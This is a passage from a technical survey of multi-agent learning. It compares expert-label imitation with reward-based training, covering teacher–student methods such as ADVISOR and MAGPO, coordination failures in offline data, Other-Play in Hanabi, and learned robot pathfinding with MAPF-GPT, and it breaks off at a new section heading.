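The most direct remedy is an expert that sees only what the student sees, such as a person steering a robot from its own camera feed. Weihs and colleagues tested students and experts with different ranges of vision on a two-dimensional lighthouse task, where the goal is in one corner of a square, and trained each pairing 25 times. Students did almost as well as possible when their experts saw exactly as far as they did. They did much worse when the expert saw even slightly farther, although the largest differences in vision did not always give the worst results.

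An expert that sees only what the agents see is hard to obtain automatically. A planner is fast because it sees everything, and finding the best policy under a restricted view is the problem the labels were meant to avoid. Matching the views does not guarantee success. When student and expert both saw seven cells in each direction, within a budget of 300,000 steps, cloning came within 5% of the best possible performance in 72% of runs, but DAgger did so in only 8%.

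ADVISOR keeps the all-seeing expert but follows it only where the student could reproduce its choices. It works in three steps:

1. Add a second output to the student's network and train it purely by imitation. It learns the averaged policy, so it shows what copying can achieve in each situation.
2. Measure how far the expert's action probabilities $p$ are from this output's probabilities $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p,q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. It is zero when the two agree.
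3. Train the main policy on a mixture of the imitation loss, with weight $w = e^{-\alpha\,\text{KL}}$, and a reinforcement learning loss, with weight $1-w$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the student quicker to abandon the expert.

In the lighthouse, before the agent can see either end, the expert gives one direction probability 1 and the second output gives it 0.5, so the divergence is $\ln 2$. With $\alpha = 4$, the imitation loss gets a weight of $1/16$, and the agent learns mostly from reward. Once an end is in view, the two distributions nearly match, the weight rises to nearly 1, and the agent copies the expert.

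ADVISOR needs a reward and an expert that can label any situation the learner reaches. A variant for stored demonstrations weights the imitation loss in the same way and trains on reward separately. Weihs and colleagues also tested ADVISOR on a team of three agents that had to cover three landmarks. The agents had limited vision, while the experts could see everything. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. Training on reward alone reached −456.0, imitation with DAgger −416.7, a fixed sum of the imitation and reward losses −424.6, and ADVISOR −405.6. Imitation beat reward here even though the experts saw more than the agents, so such experts can still be worth copying.

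When nobody can specify a reward, the method of Vuorio and colleagues infers one from the demonstrations and adds an estimated penalty for moves missing from them, such as listening. The agent then practises in a simulator with these rewards. Someone has to supply the penalty estimate, and a poor one could make the agent explore too much or too little.

### Splitting a central controller among agents

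For a team, the expert that sees more is often a single controller that receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's actions. Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019), in *CESMA*, trained such a controller on the team reward, as if the team were one agent. They then used a version of DAgger to teach separate agents to copy it, each using only its own observations.

When two team situations look the same to agent $i$ but lead the controller to give it different actions, the agent has to choose one response for both, so it will sometimes be wrong. Lin and colleagues assume that any set of separate agents disagrees with the controller at a rate of at least $c_p$ per step, and conclude that decentralised agents always perform worse than the controller, however many rounds of training they get.

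Their theorem supports a weaker claim. With $T$ steps in the task, and a number of training rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $T$, it bounds the team's cost $J$:

$$J(\text{team}) \le J(\text{controller}) + T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

The number $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average disagreement rate that any separate agents could have achieved on the data from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant. The published version then replaces $\epsilon_N$ with $c_p$, but that step does not follow, because the assumption makes $c_p$ a lower bound on $\epsilon_N$, not an upper bound. The assumption instead limits how strong the guarantee can be. If agents must disagree with the controller at least 5% of the time over 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost can never fall below 5, even after unlimited training. The actual extra cost might still be zero, because an agent can disagree with the controller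 and do just as well.

In experiments by Lin and colleagues, separate agents sometimes performed almost as well as the controller they copied. One task required agents to spread out over several landmarks, and the only information missing from an agent's observations was how fast its teammates were moving. The controller needed about 50,000 episodes to reach a score of −350, and the separate agents needed about 7,000 more to copy it to within 5 points. MADDPG, a standard method that trains separate agents on reward with centralised critics, took from 80,000 to more than 100,000 episodes to reach that level. The controller that supplied the labels had itself learned from reward, so the reduction of 30% or more in episodes came from solving the task centrally first and then copying the solution. Each comparison used three training runs. Agents were quickest to copy a controller whose training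 had been stopped early, which suggests that simpler behaviour is easier to decentralise.

If the agents can communicate, they can avoid this loss. A second theorem removes the loss from hidden information if each agent's incoming messages differ whenever the controller would choose a different action for it. Sending every observation to everyone would meet this condition, but agents can often meet it by sending much less. In the lighthouse, a teammate standing at one end would need to send only one bit, indicating whether the goal is there.

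The agents have no labelled messages to copy, so they learn what to send from the receiver's error, as in the lever game. Lin and colleagues tested this with a speaker that sees which of three landmarks is the goal and a listener that has to reach the goal but can't see which landmark it is. Both the controller and the agents that copied it learned almost immediately, while MADDPG's results varied much more. In preliminary tests, training movement with labels and messages with reward did not work well.

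### Keeping the teacher within the team's reach

Agents that cannot communicate need a teacher whose behaviour they can reproduce. They can fail to reproduce it even when no information is hidden from them, as *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) shows with three agents that must each name a number so that the total is 10. All three know the target. A central teacher can have them choose in turn, so that the first names 3 or 4 at random, the second names 3, and the third names whatever brings the total to 10. Agents that copy this teacher but choose at the same time learn that the first and third each name 3 or 4 with equal probability, and they reach 10 in only half of their attempts.

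Their method, MAGPO, trains a central guider and the separate agents, called learners, together. The guider chooses actions in sequence, and each choice can depend on the earlier ones:

$$\mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \mu(a_1 \mid s)\;\mu(a_2 \mid s, a_1)\cdots\mu(a_n \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

The learners' joint policy $\pi$ is factorised. Each round has four steps:

1. The guider acts in the environment and collects experience.
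2. Reinforcement learning improves the guider. In the idealised version, the new guider is $\hat\mu_k(\mathbf{a} \mid s) \propto \pi_k(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,\mathbf{a})}$, where $Q$ is the value of the joint action and $\eta$ the step size. If one joint action is worth 1 more than another and $\eta = 0.5$, its relative probability grows by a factor of 1.65.
3. The learners move as close to the new guider as a factorised policy can, by minimising $\text{KL}(\pi, \hat\mu_k)$.
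4. The guider goes back to the learners' new policy. This is always possible, because a guider that can use earlier choices can also ignore them.

The fourth step prevents the teacher from drifting further and further from what the team can do. With full observability and exact calculations, the team's expected return never falls from one round to the next. The learners could have kept their old policy in step 3, so the new one must be at least as close to the guider. Substituting the formula for $\hat\mu_k$ into that comparison gives

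$$\eta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k+1}}[Q] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[Q]\right) \;\ge\; \text{KL}(\pi_{k+1}, \pi_k) \;\ge\; 0$$

In every state, the new policy therefore chooses joint actions that are on average at least as valuable as the old policy's. A standard result in reinforcement learning implies that its return over the whole task is also at least as high.

Even with the guarantee, the team may not become the best one possible. A team that always plays (b, b) in the climbing game would keep doing so, because step 2 multiplies the old probabilities and cannot raise one that is zero.

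The direction of the divergence in step 3 matters too. In the number game, $\text{KL}(\pi, \hat\mu_k)$ is infinite if the learners ever produce a total that the guider never does, which rules out independent guessing. Always naming 4, 3 and 3 gives a divergence of only $\ln 2$. Ordinary cloning uses the reverse divergence, which favours independent guessing. MAGPO's practical version loses some of the protection against guessing because it compares each learner with the guider separately, on experience the guider collected. When the guider has the third agent sometimes name 3 and sometimes 4, that comparison again favours an even split between the two.

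The practical version therefore limits the guider directly, so that the ratio of its probability for an action to the learner's should stay between $1/\delta$ and $\delta$. If $\delta = 1.5$ and the learner gives an action probability 0.2, the guider may give it between 0.13 and 0.3. The learners also train a little on the reward itself. The proof does not cover these approximations or partial observability.

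Li and colleagues tested MAGPO on 43 tasks from six families, with ten runs per task and 20 million steps per run. It beat every method with decentralised execution on 32 tasks, and on 20 tasks it also beat Sable and MAT, whose agents still choose in sequence at run time. In the table, Sable is both a competitor and MAGPO's guider. Plain copying is the same teacher–student training without the limit on the guider or the extra reward training. In the number tasks, the team gets more reward if an opponent cannot guess the first agent's choice, which discourages fixed answers.

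| Task | MAGPO | Plain copying | MAPPO (no teacher) | Sable (centralised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, 3 agents, targets up to 30 | 153.1 | 112.0 | 156.4 | 153.7 |
| Number game, 5 agents, targets up to 80 | 157.6 | 19.6 | 142.5 | 48.4 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 31.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 |
| Large warehouse, 4 robots, hard | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| StarCraft-style battle, 10 against 11 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

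The gap is clearest in the tiny warehouse, where Sable did very well but copying a central teacher without restraint produced a team that delivered about half as much as one trained with MAPPO, which had no teacher. MAGPO recovered much of the difference. Across all 15 warehouse tasks, MAGPO beat every decentralised method, while plain copying and MAPPO were about even, splitting the tasks eight to seven.

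Li and colleagues suspect that plain copying fails in the number game because the central teacher learns behaviour that separate agents cannot reproduce. But with five agents, the teacher, Sable, scored only 48.4, so its weakness probably explains part of the failure. MAGPO scored more than three times as much as the method it used as its guider, which suggests that keeping a teacher close to its students can also help the teacher learn.

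How tight the limit should be depends on the task. A small $\delta$ worked better in the five-agent number game, but on a medium-sized warehouse it restricted a guider that the robots could have copied. The best guider also depends on the task. MAT learned badly on a task with ten agents and ten landmarks, and MAGPO did badly there with MAT as its guider, but MAT was the better guider on a large warehouse with eight robots.

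In all these tests the guider saw the agents' combined observations, not the true state of the world. The experiments therefore cover cases where information is spread across the team, but not cases where the expert knows something no agent can see.

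## When several joint solutions are equally good

In the number game, copying failed because the teacher reached 10 in several ways and the independent agents mixed them together. Many team tasks have this structure. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can both keep right or both keep left, but they collide if only one of them keeps right. Keeping right is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if everyone follows it.

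Labelled solutions can fail to teach a team to coordinate if they mix too many conventions. A team trained with a shared reward usually settles on one convention, but another team may settle on a different one.

### Correct labels that do not fit together

In the original lever game, every label came from one rule, which sorted the agents by ID. Suppose instead that in each round an expert randomly picks one of the 120 ways to give five agents five different levers. Every such assignment earns the full score, so every label is correct. But an agent's label is now equally likely to be any of the five levers, regardless of its ID or the messages it receives. The cloning loss is lowest when the agent gives each lever a probability of 0.2.

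Five agents that choose this way pull levers at random. They score about 0.67 on average, and they pull five different levers in 120 of the $5^5 = 3{,}125$ equally likely combinations, or 3.8% of rounds. More labels would not help, because the network already predicts them as well as possible.

CommNet's agents could still use their messages to sort themselves by ID, but training on the loss would discourage it. Suppose each agent gave the lever from the sorting rule a probability of 0.96 and every other lever 0.01. The team would cover all five levers in about 82% of rounds, but its loss would be about 3.69 per agent because four labels in five would differ from the rule's choice. Random play would have a lower loss, $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$.

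A factorised policy cannot both match the labels and play perfectly, whatever mixture it uses. If two agents choose independently and each sometimes pulls lever 3, they will sometimes pull it in the same round. To avoid every clash, each agent must therefore use only levers that no teammate ever pulls. With five agents and five levers, that leaves one lever each, so a perfect factorised team follows a single assignment in any given situation, whereas the labels follow 120.

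The problem gets worse as teams grow. *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which all $n$ agents must choose 0 or all must choose 1, and each solution appears in half the data. If each agent learns to copy the data independently, all $2^n$ combinations of choices are equally likely, and only two are right. The team then succeeds half the time with two agents, 6% of the time with five and 0.2% of the time with ten.

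With continuous actions, a network trained on squared error predicts the average of its labels. If half the demonstrations steer left round a pillar and half steer right, the average goes into the pillar. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) found few such conflicts in standard simulated tasks for single robots, where simple regression remained competitive. Teams may face more such conflicts, because each teammate adds another choice to agree on.

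### Recorded data with rewards attached

Agents can still struggle to coordinate when they learn from recorded rewards. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed record of observations, actions and rewards, with no further practice in the environment. In *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*, Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2024) divide the difficulty into two parts. Agents have to agree on which solution to aim for (strategy agreement) and then adjust to each other's exact behaviour (strategy fine-tuning).

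The test of the first part used two agents that each go left or right and earn 1 if they choose the same direction. Three data sets recorded players with different habits, and each trained agent took the action to which it assigned the highest probability. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Data set | Agent 1 goes right | Agent 2 goes right | Average score in the data | Cloned team |
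|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 75% | 75% | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Unfavourable | 25% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.00 |

On the unfavourable data, agent 1 learns to go left and agent 2 to go right, so they never match and do worse than the players they copied. Recording rewards does not solve this. A critic can learn that both matching pairs are worth 1 and both mismatches 0, but an agent still cannot tell which matching pair its teammate will aim for. MAIQL, an offline method with centralised training, also scored 0 on the unfavourable data because its design keeps agents close to the recorded behaviour.

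Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, show that learners can fail even if they know the reward function exactly. In their game, two players each choose a number between −1 and 1, and the team earns the product:

$$R(a_x, a_y) = a_x a_y$$

The best results are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which both earn 1. Each player improves by following the slope of the reward with respect to its own number:

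$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_x} = a_y, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial a_y} = a_x$$

Player x should therefore raise its number when its partner's number is positive. Many offline methods, however, fill in the partner's recorded number instead of its present one. Averaged over the data, the updates become

$$\Delta a_x \propto \bar a_y, \qquad \Delta a_y \propto \bar a_x$$

where $\bar a_x$ and $\bar a_y$ are the average recorded numbers. Neither update depends on what the players are doing now. In one of Tilbury and colleagues' data sets, the numbers covered the whole range evenly and happened to average $\bar a_x = -0.02$ and $\bar a_y = 0.04$. Player x then keeps raising its number and player y keeps lowering its own. Suppose they start at (0.5, 0.5), where both ought to go up. After 25 steps of size 1 they are at (1, 0) and earn nothing, and after 75 they are at (1, −1), the worst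 result possible.

A larger sample would bring the two averages closer to zero, but they would still have opposite signs about half the time. Data gathered around a good solution can also mislead. Another of their games has the reward $R = -(a_x^2 + a_y^2) - 4(a_x a_y)^2 + 5a_x a_y$, with two equal peaks at about (0.61, 0.61) and (−0.61, −0.61), each worth 0.56. If both players' recorded numbers have mean $\bar a$ and variance $\sigma^2$, offline learning takes each player to

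$$a^* = \frac{5\bar a}{2 + 8(\bar a^2 + \sigma^2)}$$

When the data lie exactly on a peak, the players stay there. When the data scatter around the peak with a standard deviation of 0.5, the players end at about 0.44 and earn 0.43. When the data centre on zero, the players end at (0, 0) and earn nothing, however much data they have.

In Tilbury and colleagues' product game, players that were allowed to keep practising reached a good solution even when they trained on a large store of old experience, because they kept adding new experience to it. Several offline remedies imitate this. Barde and colleagues train a model of the environment on the data and let the agents practise together inside it, with a penalty for going where the model's predictions are uncertain. Their agents scored 1.00 on all three left–right data sets. Tilbury and colleagues instead train most often on recorded joint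 actions that resemble what the team currently does. Their players reached a peak in the two-peak game.

*CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) generates new data with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise, step by step, into examples like those it trained on. It steers the model towards experience that the current team would be likely to produce, and repeats this as the team changes. CODA solved the product game and the two-peak game. Training on the original data failed in both, as did adding diffusion data that was not steered towards the current team's behaviour. On a simulated running robot with two agents controlling its joints, CODA helped most when the data included expert runs. With mediocre or poor data it was no better than unsteered diffusion, possibly because the improving team soon met situations that the data did not cover.

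### Choosing in turn

Agents can also avoid clashes by choosing one after another, as MAGPO's guider does. In the lever game with random labels, the first agent would pull any lever, the second any of the four that remain, and so on. If each agent trains on its own label together with the earlier agents' choices, cloning reproduces the expert exactly:

$$\frac15 \times \frac14 \times \frac13 \times \frac12 \times 1 = \frac{1}{120}$$

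Every correct assignment comes up equally often, and no two agents ever clash. At run time, however, decentralised agents cannot see each other's choices.

Like MAGPO, Qiao and colleagues' method, OMSD, therefore uses the order only in training. It has three parts:

1. For each agent, train a diffusion model on the recorded data. It estimates which actions were common, given the situation and the earlier agents' actions.
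2. Train a centralised critic on the recorded rewards.
3. Update the agents in order. Each one moves towards actions that the critic values highly and that were common in the data beside what the earlier agents now do.

Each trained policy outputs a single action for a given situation, so the team commits to one solution and all agents can act at the same time.

In a test with the product game, the data formed two clusters, around (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). OMSD earned 1 in every run. Methods that tied each agent to its own recorded behaviour averaged 0 with a spread of 1, which would happen if half the runs ended in a correct corner and half in a wrong one. On nine data sets from three simulated tasks, in which agents cover landmarks or chase prey, OMSD averaged 126.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The next best method averaged 87.3 and plain cloning 20.6.

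OMSD did not always score highest. With expert data on the landmark task, it scored 102.3, while another diffusion method scored 126.3. Most of the other methods' scores come from earlier papers, so these are comparisons of whole systems. Qiao and colleagues also shuffled the order of the agents, which made little difference.

### Inferring hidden roles

Sometimes the labels conflict only because the record leaves something out. If a hidden fact $z$ determines which solution the experts were using, their joint behaviour is

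$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \sum_z P(z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i, z)$$

Given $z$, each agent can choose independently without spoiling the solution. The learner must recover $z$ from the data, and at run time all the agents must use the same value of $z$.

In team sports, $z$ is mostly the assignment of players to roles. Football tracking data record where each player was but not which role they were playing, and players may swap roles during a move. If "player 3" is a left defender in one sequence and a right defender in the next, a network trained to imitate player 3 gets contradictory examples. In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Le, Yue and colleagues (2017) infer the roles while training the policies. Their method uses a statistical model of how players in each role tend to move to assign each recorded player to a role, then trains each role's policy on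 the data from the players assigned to it. It then runs the policies together on the sequences, refits the role model to the resulting movements, and repeats the cycle.

The first test was a grid game in which four predators must surround one prey. Each expert attacked from a fixed side, but the training data did not include which side. The results after ten rounds of training with DAgger were as follows.

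| | Games without a capture | Average steps to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2% | 18.3 |
| Copies with inferred roles | 8% | 22 |
| Copies with arbitrary roles | 70% | 42 |

The copies with arbitrary roles had an advantage in this comparison because their prey had to move after all the predators. Without this advantage, they failed almost every time.

The football data covered 45 professional matches, cut into 7,500 defensive sequences. Le and colleagues trained policies for ten defenders and measured the average distance between the policies' positions and those of the real players. Inferring roles reduced this distance substantially, and separate policies did almost as well as one central network that controlled every player. These results show only that the policies moved like the professionals, because the data contained no score for defending well.

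### Diffusion policies and watching the partner

Diffusion models can also generate the actions themselves. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of moves. Because different noise can lead to different sequences, the policy can learn to pass a pillar on the left or on the right without averaging the two. But two robots that draw their noise separately could still pick different sides.

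*MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own diffusion policy, which observes the other agents' positions. An agent plans a sequence of moves, carries out only the first few, then observes again and replans. In a simulated task, two agents had to swap places around an obstacle, and the demonstrations contained six ways of doing it. The table shows how many runs out of 100 ended in a collision.

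| Method | With the other agent | With the obstacle | Any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 18 | 98 | 98 |
| Diffusion policy that cannot see the partner | 52 | 1 | 52 |
| MIMIC-D | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Plain cloning learned the average path, which ran straight through the obstacle. Diffusion alone removed that error, and letting each agent see its partner removed most of the collisions between agents. The last two rows use the same labels and differ only in what the agents could observe, so the improvement came from the extra information.

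In another simulation, two robot arms had to lift a pot together and carry it around either side of an obstacle. MIMIC-D succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, while cloning and the diffusion policy without sight of the partner failed every time. On real arms carrying a basket, MIMIC-D succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts after only 16 demonstrations. The arms sometimes started in opposite directions, then moved in the same direction after replanning.

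This kind of agreement takes time. If two agents picked a side at random and picked again whenever they disagreed, the chance that they still disagreed would halve with each pick, to about 3% after five. A round of the lever game allows only one pick. Dong and colleagues report that in highly symmetrical settings, agents can still choose incompatible solutions or stall while trying to avoid each other.

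### Reward settles on one solution, but which one varies

Training on reward in a live environment avoids most of this trouble, because each agent responds to what its partner does now. In the product game, the slopes for the two players' current numbers imply that

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a_x + a_y) = a_x + a_y, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(a_x - a_y) = -(a_x - a_y)$$

The difference between the players shrinks while their sum grows, so they end up agreeing. Players that start at (0.3, −0.1) go to (1, 1), and players that start at (0.1, −0.3) go to (−1, −1). Both pairs earn the maximum, and which solution they reach depends only on where they start.

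A neural network starts from random weights. If two laboratories each train a pair of players and then exchange one, half of the new pairs will choose opposite corners and earn −1. Barde and colleagues saw the same thing with an arm in which a different agent controlled each of the two joints. Depending on the random seed, the same training method produced teams that bent the arm clockwise or anticlockwise. To test cloning, they trained agents on a mix of recordings from both kinds of team. The cloned agents matched the experts when each could see the whole arm, but scored 76% of the way from random play to expert play when each saw only its own joint and the target.

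Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with unfamiliar partners without practising together first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with another lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play, which means practising only with each other, settle on one of the nine and score 1. When they meet agents from another training run, they match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Strangers would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, which they can all identify because it is the only one with a different value.

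Other-Play changes the training so that agents find the odd lever by themselves. It uses the task's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. Instead of training beside its usual partner, an agent trains beside a partner whose labels have been shuffled by a random symmetry $\phi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\left(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)\right)\right]$$

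Any of the nine equal levers now earns 0.11 on average in training too, and the odd lever earns 0.9.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner the colour or rank of some of the partner's cards. The aim is to play each colour's cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. Because hints are scarce, skilled players use them to convey more than their literal meaning.

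Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training | Score with own partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play and auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

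All four methods look the same in the first column, so a team's own score is almost no help in predicting how it will do with partners it hasn't trained with. One self-play agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent, and 45% of those games ended in three mistakes. With the self-play agent they averaged 9.15 points, and 85% of the games ended that way. Hu and colleagues had picked a strong self-play agent for the comparison, one that scored about 21 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

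Other-Play does not remove every convention. An agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", because shuffling the colours does not change that code. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Other-Play agents tend to rely on hints about rank, but an extra reward of 0.25 for each colour hint produced agents that relied mostly on colour. Methods that avoid arbitrary conventions also do badly with partners who use them, as *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a miniature Hanabi with two equally good, symmetrical conventions and a safe fallback.

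People who play Hanabi often do have conventions, and recorded games contain them. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built simulated human partners from 101,096 two-player games on a website whose players share a set of conventions. They first cloned the players, then improved the clones by self-play with a penalty for drifting from the cloned behaviour. Without the penalty, the agents were weak, incompatible with human play, or both. The researchers released only 1,858 of the games, so that others could compete to make the best use of a small data set. The table gives average scores with the simulated partners. Three mistakes reduce the score to zero here, so these scores are not comparable with those from the board game club.

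| Method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to a cloned human | about 101,000 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 |
| Best reply to a cloned human | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Cloning alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

The best-reply method clones human play, then trains a new agent on the game's reward with the clone as its fixed partner. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret their partners' moves as if the partners had acted at random, so that a hint conveys only its literal meaning.

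Training on a few labels alone was nearly useless, probably because a cloned player in an unfamiliar position can easily make the three mistakes that lose all its points. Off-belief learning, which used no human data, did better than any method that used the small set of labels, so labels are not the only way to learn to play well with people. With the full record, however, the best-reply method did better than off-belief learning. The simulated partners were built from that record, which may favour methods trained on it.

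### Overcooked and Diplomacy

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained some agents by self-play and others with a model trained to mimic human players. The self-play agents did very well with each other, but with the human model they did significantly worse than the agents that had trained with it. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people, and the advantage seemed to come from adapting to what the person was doing.

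*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how human players and models cloned from human play divided the cooking and delivering in three kitchens. The clones did not cover the full range of human behaviour, so an agent that does well with them may still meet a person whose habits are new to it.

Dizdarević and colleagues cite research on Hanabi and Diplomacy as evidence that reinforcement learning fits a group's conventions better when a penalty keeps the learned policy close to a model of how that group plays. Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances, is only partly cooperative, but its players also need to understand each other's habits.

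### Why a label can identify a convention

Self-play cannot teach an agent which of several equally good solutions its future partners use, however long it runs. Suppose two partners get a reward of 1 if they pull the same one of ten levers, and an agent's future partners always pull the third. Every lever earns the same reward in self-play, so the agent settles on the third in about one training run in ten. A single recorded pull by a future partner would identify the right lever. Similarly, swapping two colours throughout a Hanabi strategy leaves its self-play score unchanged, but a record of real games shows how the players use them.

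The labels have to come from the people or machines the agent will work with. Dizdarević and colleagues' players all used one family of conventions, which is part of why an agent could learn so much from their games. If half the recorded pulls came from a group that always chose the third lever and half from a group that always chose the seventh, a cloned agent would pull each lever half the time and match a partner from either group in only half of its games. It could do better only by finding out which group its partner belonged to.

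## Multi-robot pathfinding: the comparison at scale

Warehouse robots rarely have to work with unfamiliar partners, because they usually all run copies of one network. A planning program can also take just seconds to label almost any position they reach. Researchers have therefore been able to develop both label-based and reward-based training extensively for pathfinding, with simulated teams of more than a million robots.

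### The planner and the shield

Most of the labels come from LaCAM, a planner that Keisuke Okumura introduced in *LaCAM* (2022). LaCAM relies on a simpler program called PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), which picks each robot's next move in order of priority, trying first the cell that brings the robot closest to its goal. If robot B is standing in the cell PIBT tries for robot A, B inherits A's priority and must move next, which may push a third robot out of the way. If B has nowhere to go, PIBT tries A's next-best cell. A whole queue can move this way to let one robot through without any collision. But because PIBT plans only one step ahead, robots can block each other indefinitely.

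LaCAM adds a search over arrangements of the whole team, where an arrangement gives every robot's position. From one arrangement, 32 robots with five options each have up to $5^{32} \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$ joint moves. That is too many to list, so LaCAM calls PIBT to produce a single next arrangement and continues from there. When the search returns to an earlier arrangement, it adds a constraint, such as making robot 7 wait, and calls PIBT again for a different successor. According to *Anytime Multi-Agent Path Finding using Operation Parallelism in Large Neighborhood Search* (2024), LaCAM succeeds more often than PIBT alone and finds better plans. LaCAM\*, the version in *Engineering LaCAM* (2023), keeps improving its plan after finding the first one, so a longer time limit gives better labels.

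PIBT can also serve as a collision shield for a trained network. In this arrangement, known as CS-PIBT, PIBT ranks each robot's five options by the network's probabilities instead of by distance to the goal. Each robot makes its top-ranked move unless that would cause a collision, in which case PIBT finds moves that avoid it. Simpler shields make the colliding robots wait.

### From mostly reward to labels alone

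PRIMAL (2019), one of the first learned pathfinders, trained its robots on reward and used a planner's demonstrations to help them explore. DCC and SCRIMP are among its best-known successors. DCC used reward alone, and its robots also learned when to communicate. SCRIMP relied mainly on reward but included some imitation. Its robots exchange messages, and when several try to enter the same cell, they can choose again based on the estimated value of their options.

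These methods struggled when robots were densely packed. In *Work Smarter Not Harder*, Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) looked up the highest robot density at which each had solved a meaningful share of problems: 9% for PRIMAL, 6% for DCC and 11% for SCRIMP. They note that pathfinders trained on reward typically practised in small teams, such as 16 robots.

In *MAPF-GPT*, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024) trained without any reward. They ran LaCAM for up to 10 seconds on each of 3.75 million problems, with 16 to 32 robots on small mazes and maps with random obstacles. This took two workstations nearly 100 hours. Almost 40% of the recorded actions were waits, because robots that arrive early stand still until the others finish. The researchers therefore discarded 80% of the labels for waiting at the goal, which left a billion observation-action pairs, 90% of them from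 mazes.

They trained networks with 2, 6 and 85 million parameters on some or all of these labels and compared them with DCC and SCRIMP. On random maps and mazes, all three beat both rivals. On sections of city maps, the largest beat DCC and tied with SCRIMP. In a warehouse, SCRIMP did best once there were more than 128 robots, possibly because its robots could choose again after a clash. (Andreychuk and colleagues corrected SCRIMP's scores after publication, having found an error in how they had run it.)

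The gap was widest on small puzzles, where robots on a 5-by-5 grid must use side pockets to get past each other. The table gives results with four robots.

| Method | Learned from | Success rate | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPF-GPT, 85 million parameters | labels | 0.99 | 66 |
| MAPF-GPT, 2 million parameters | labels | 0.89 | 122 |
| SCRIMP | reward and labels | 0.76 | 132 |
| DCC | reward | 0.54 | 169 |
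| LaCAM | (planner) | 1.00 | 33 |

These results are weaker evidence for training with labels than they appear. Andreychuk and colleagues used the published versions of DCC and SCRIMP, which had trained only on random maps, while MAPF-GPT had trained mostly on mazes. That may explain much of its lead on mazes and puzzles. MAPF-GPT also led on random maps, where their training gave DCC and SCRIMP an advantage. But on the warehouse and city maps, which were new to all three, it had no overall advantage over SCRIMP.

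MAPF-GPT's input also includes a good deal of planning. For every free cell in a robot's window, the input gives how much closer to the goal that cell is by the shortest path. Hiding these numbers from the 6-million-parameter network cut its success rate from 97.6% to 25.8% on random maps and from 74.6% to 15.1% on mazes.

A method trained with reward also outperformed one trained on labels in a variant of the task where each robot receives a new goal whenever it reaches the old one. Andreychuk and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-million-parameter MAPF-GPT network on 90 million more labels from a planner suited to this setting. Follower, which combines reward training with path planning, still reached more goals per step on all four map types. In the warehouse, Follower reached 2.73 goals per step, compared with 1.27 for MAPF-GPT and 2.35 for the planner that had supplied the labels.

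### Labelling the mistakes

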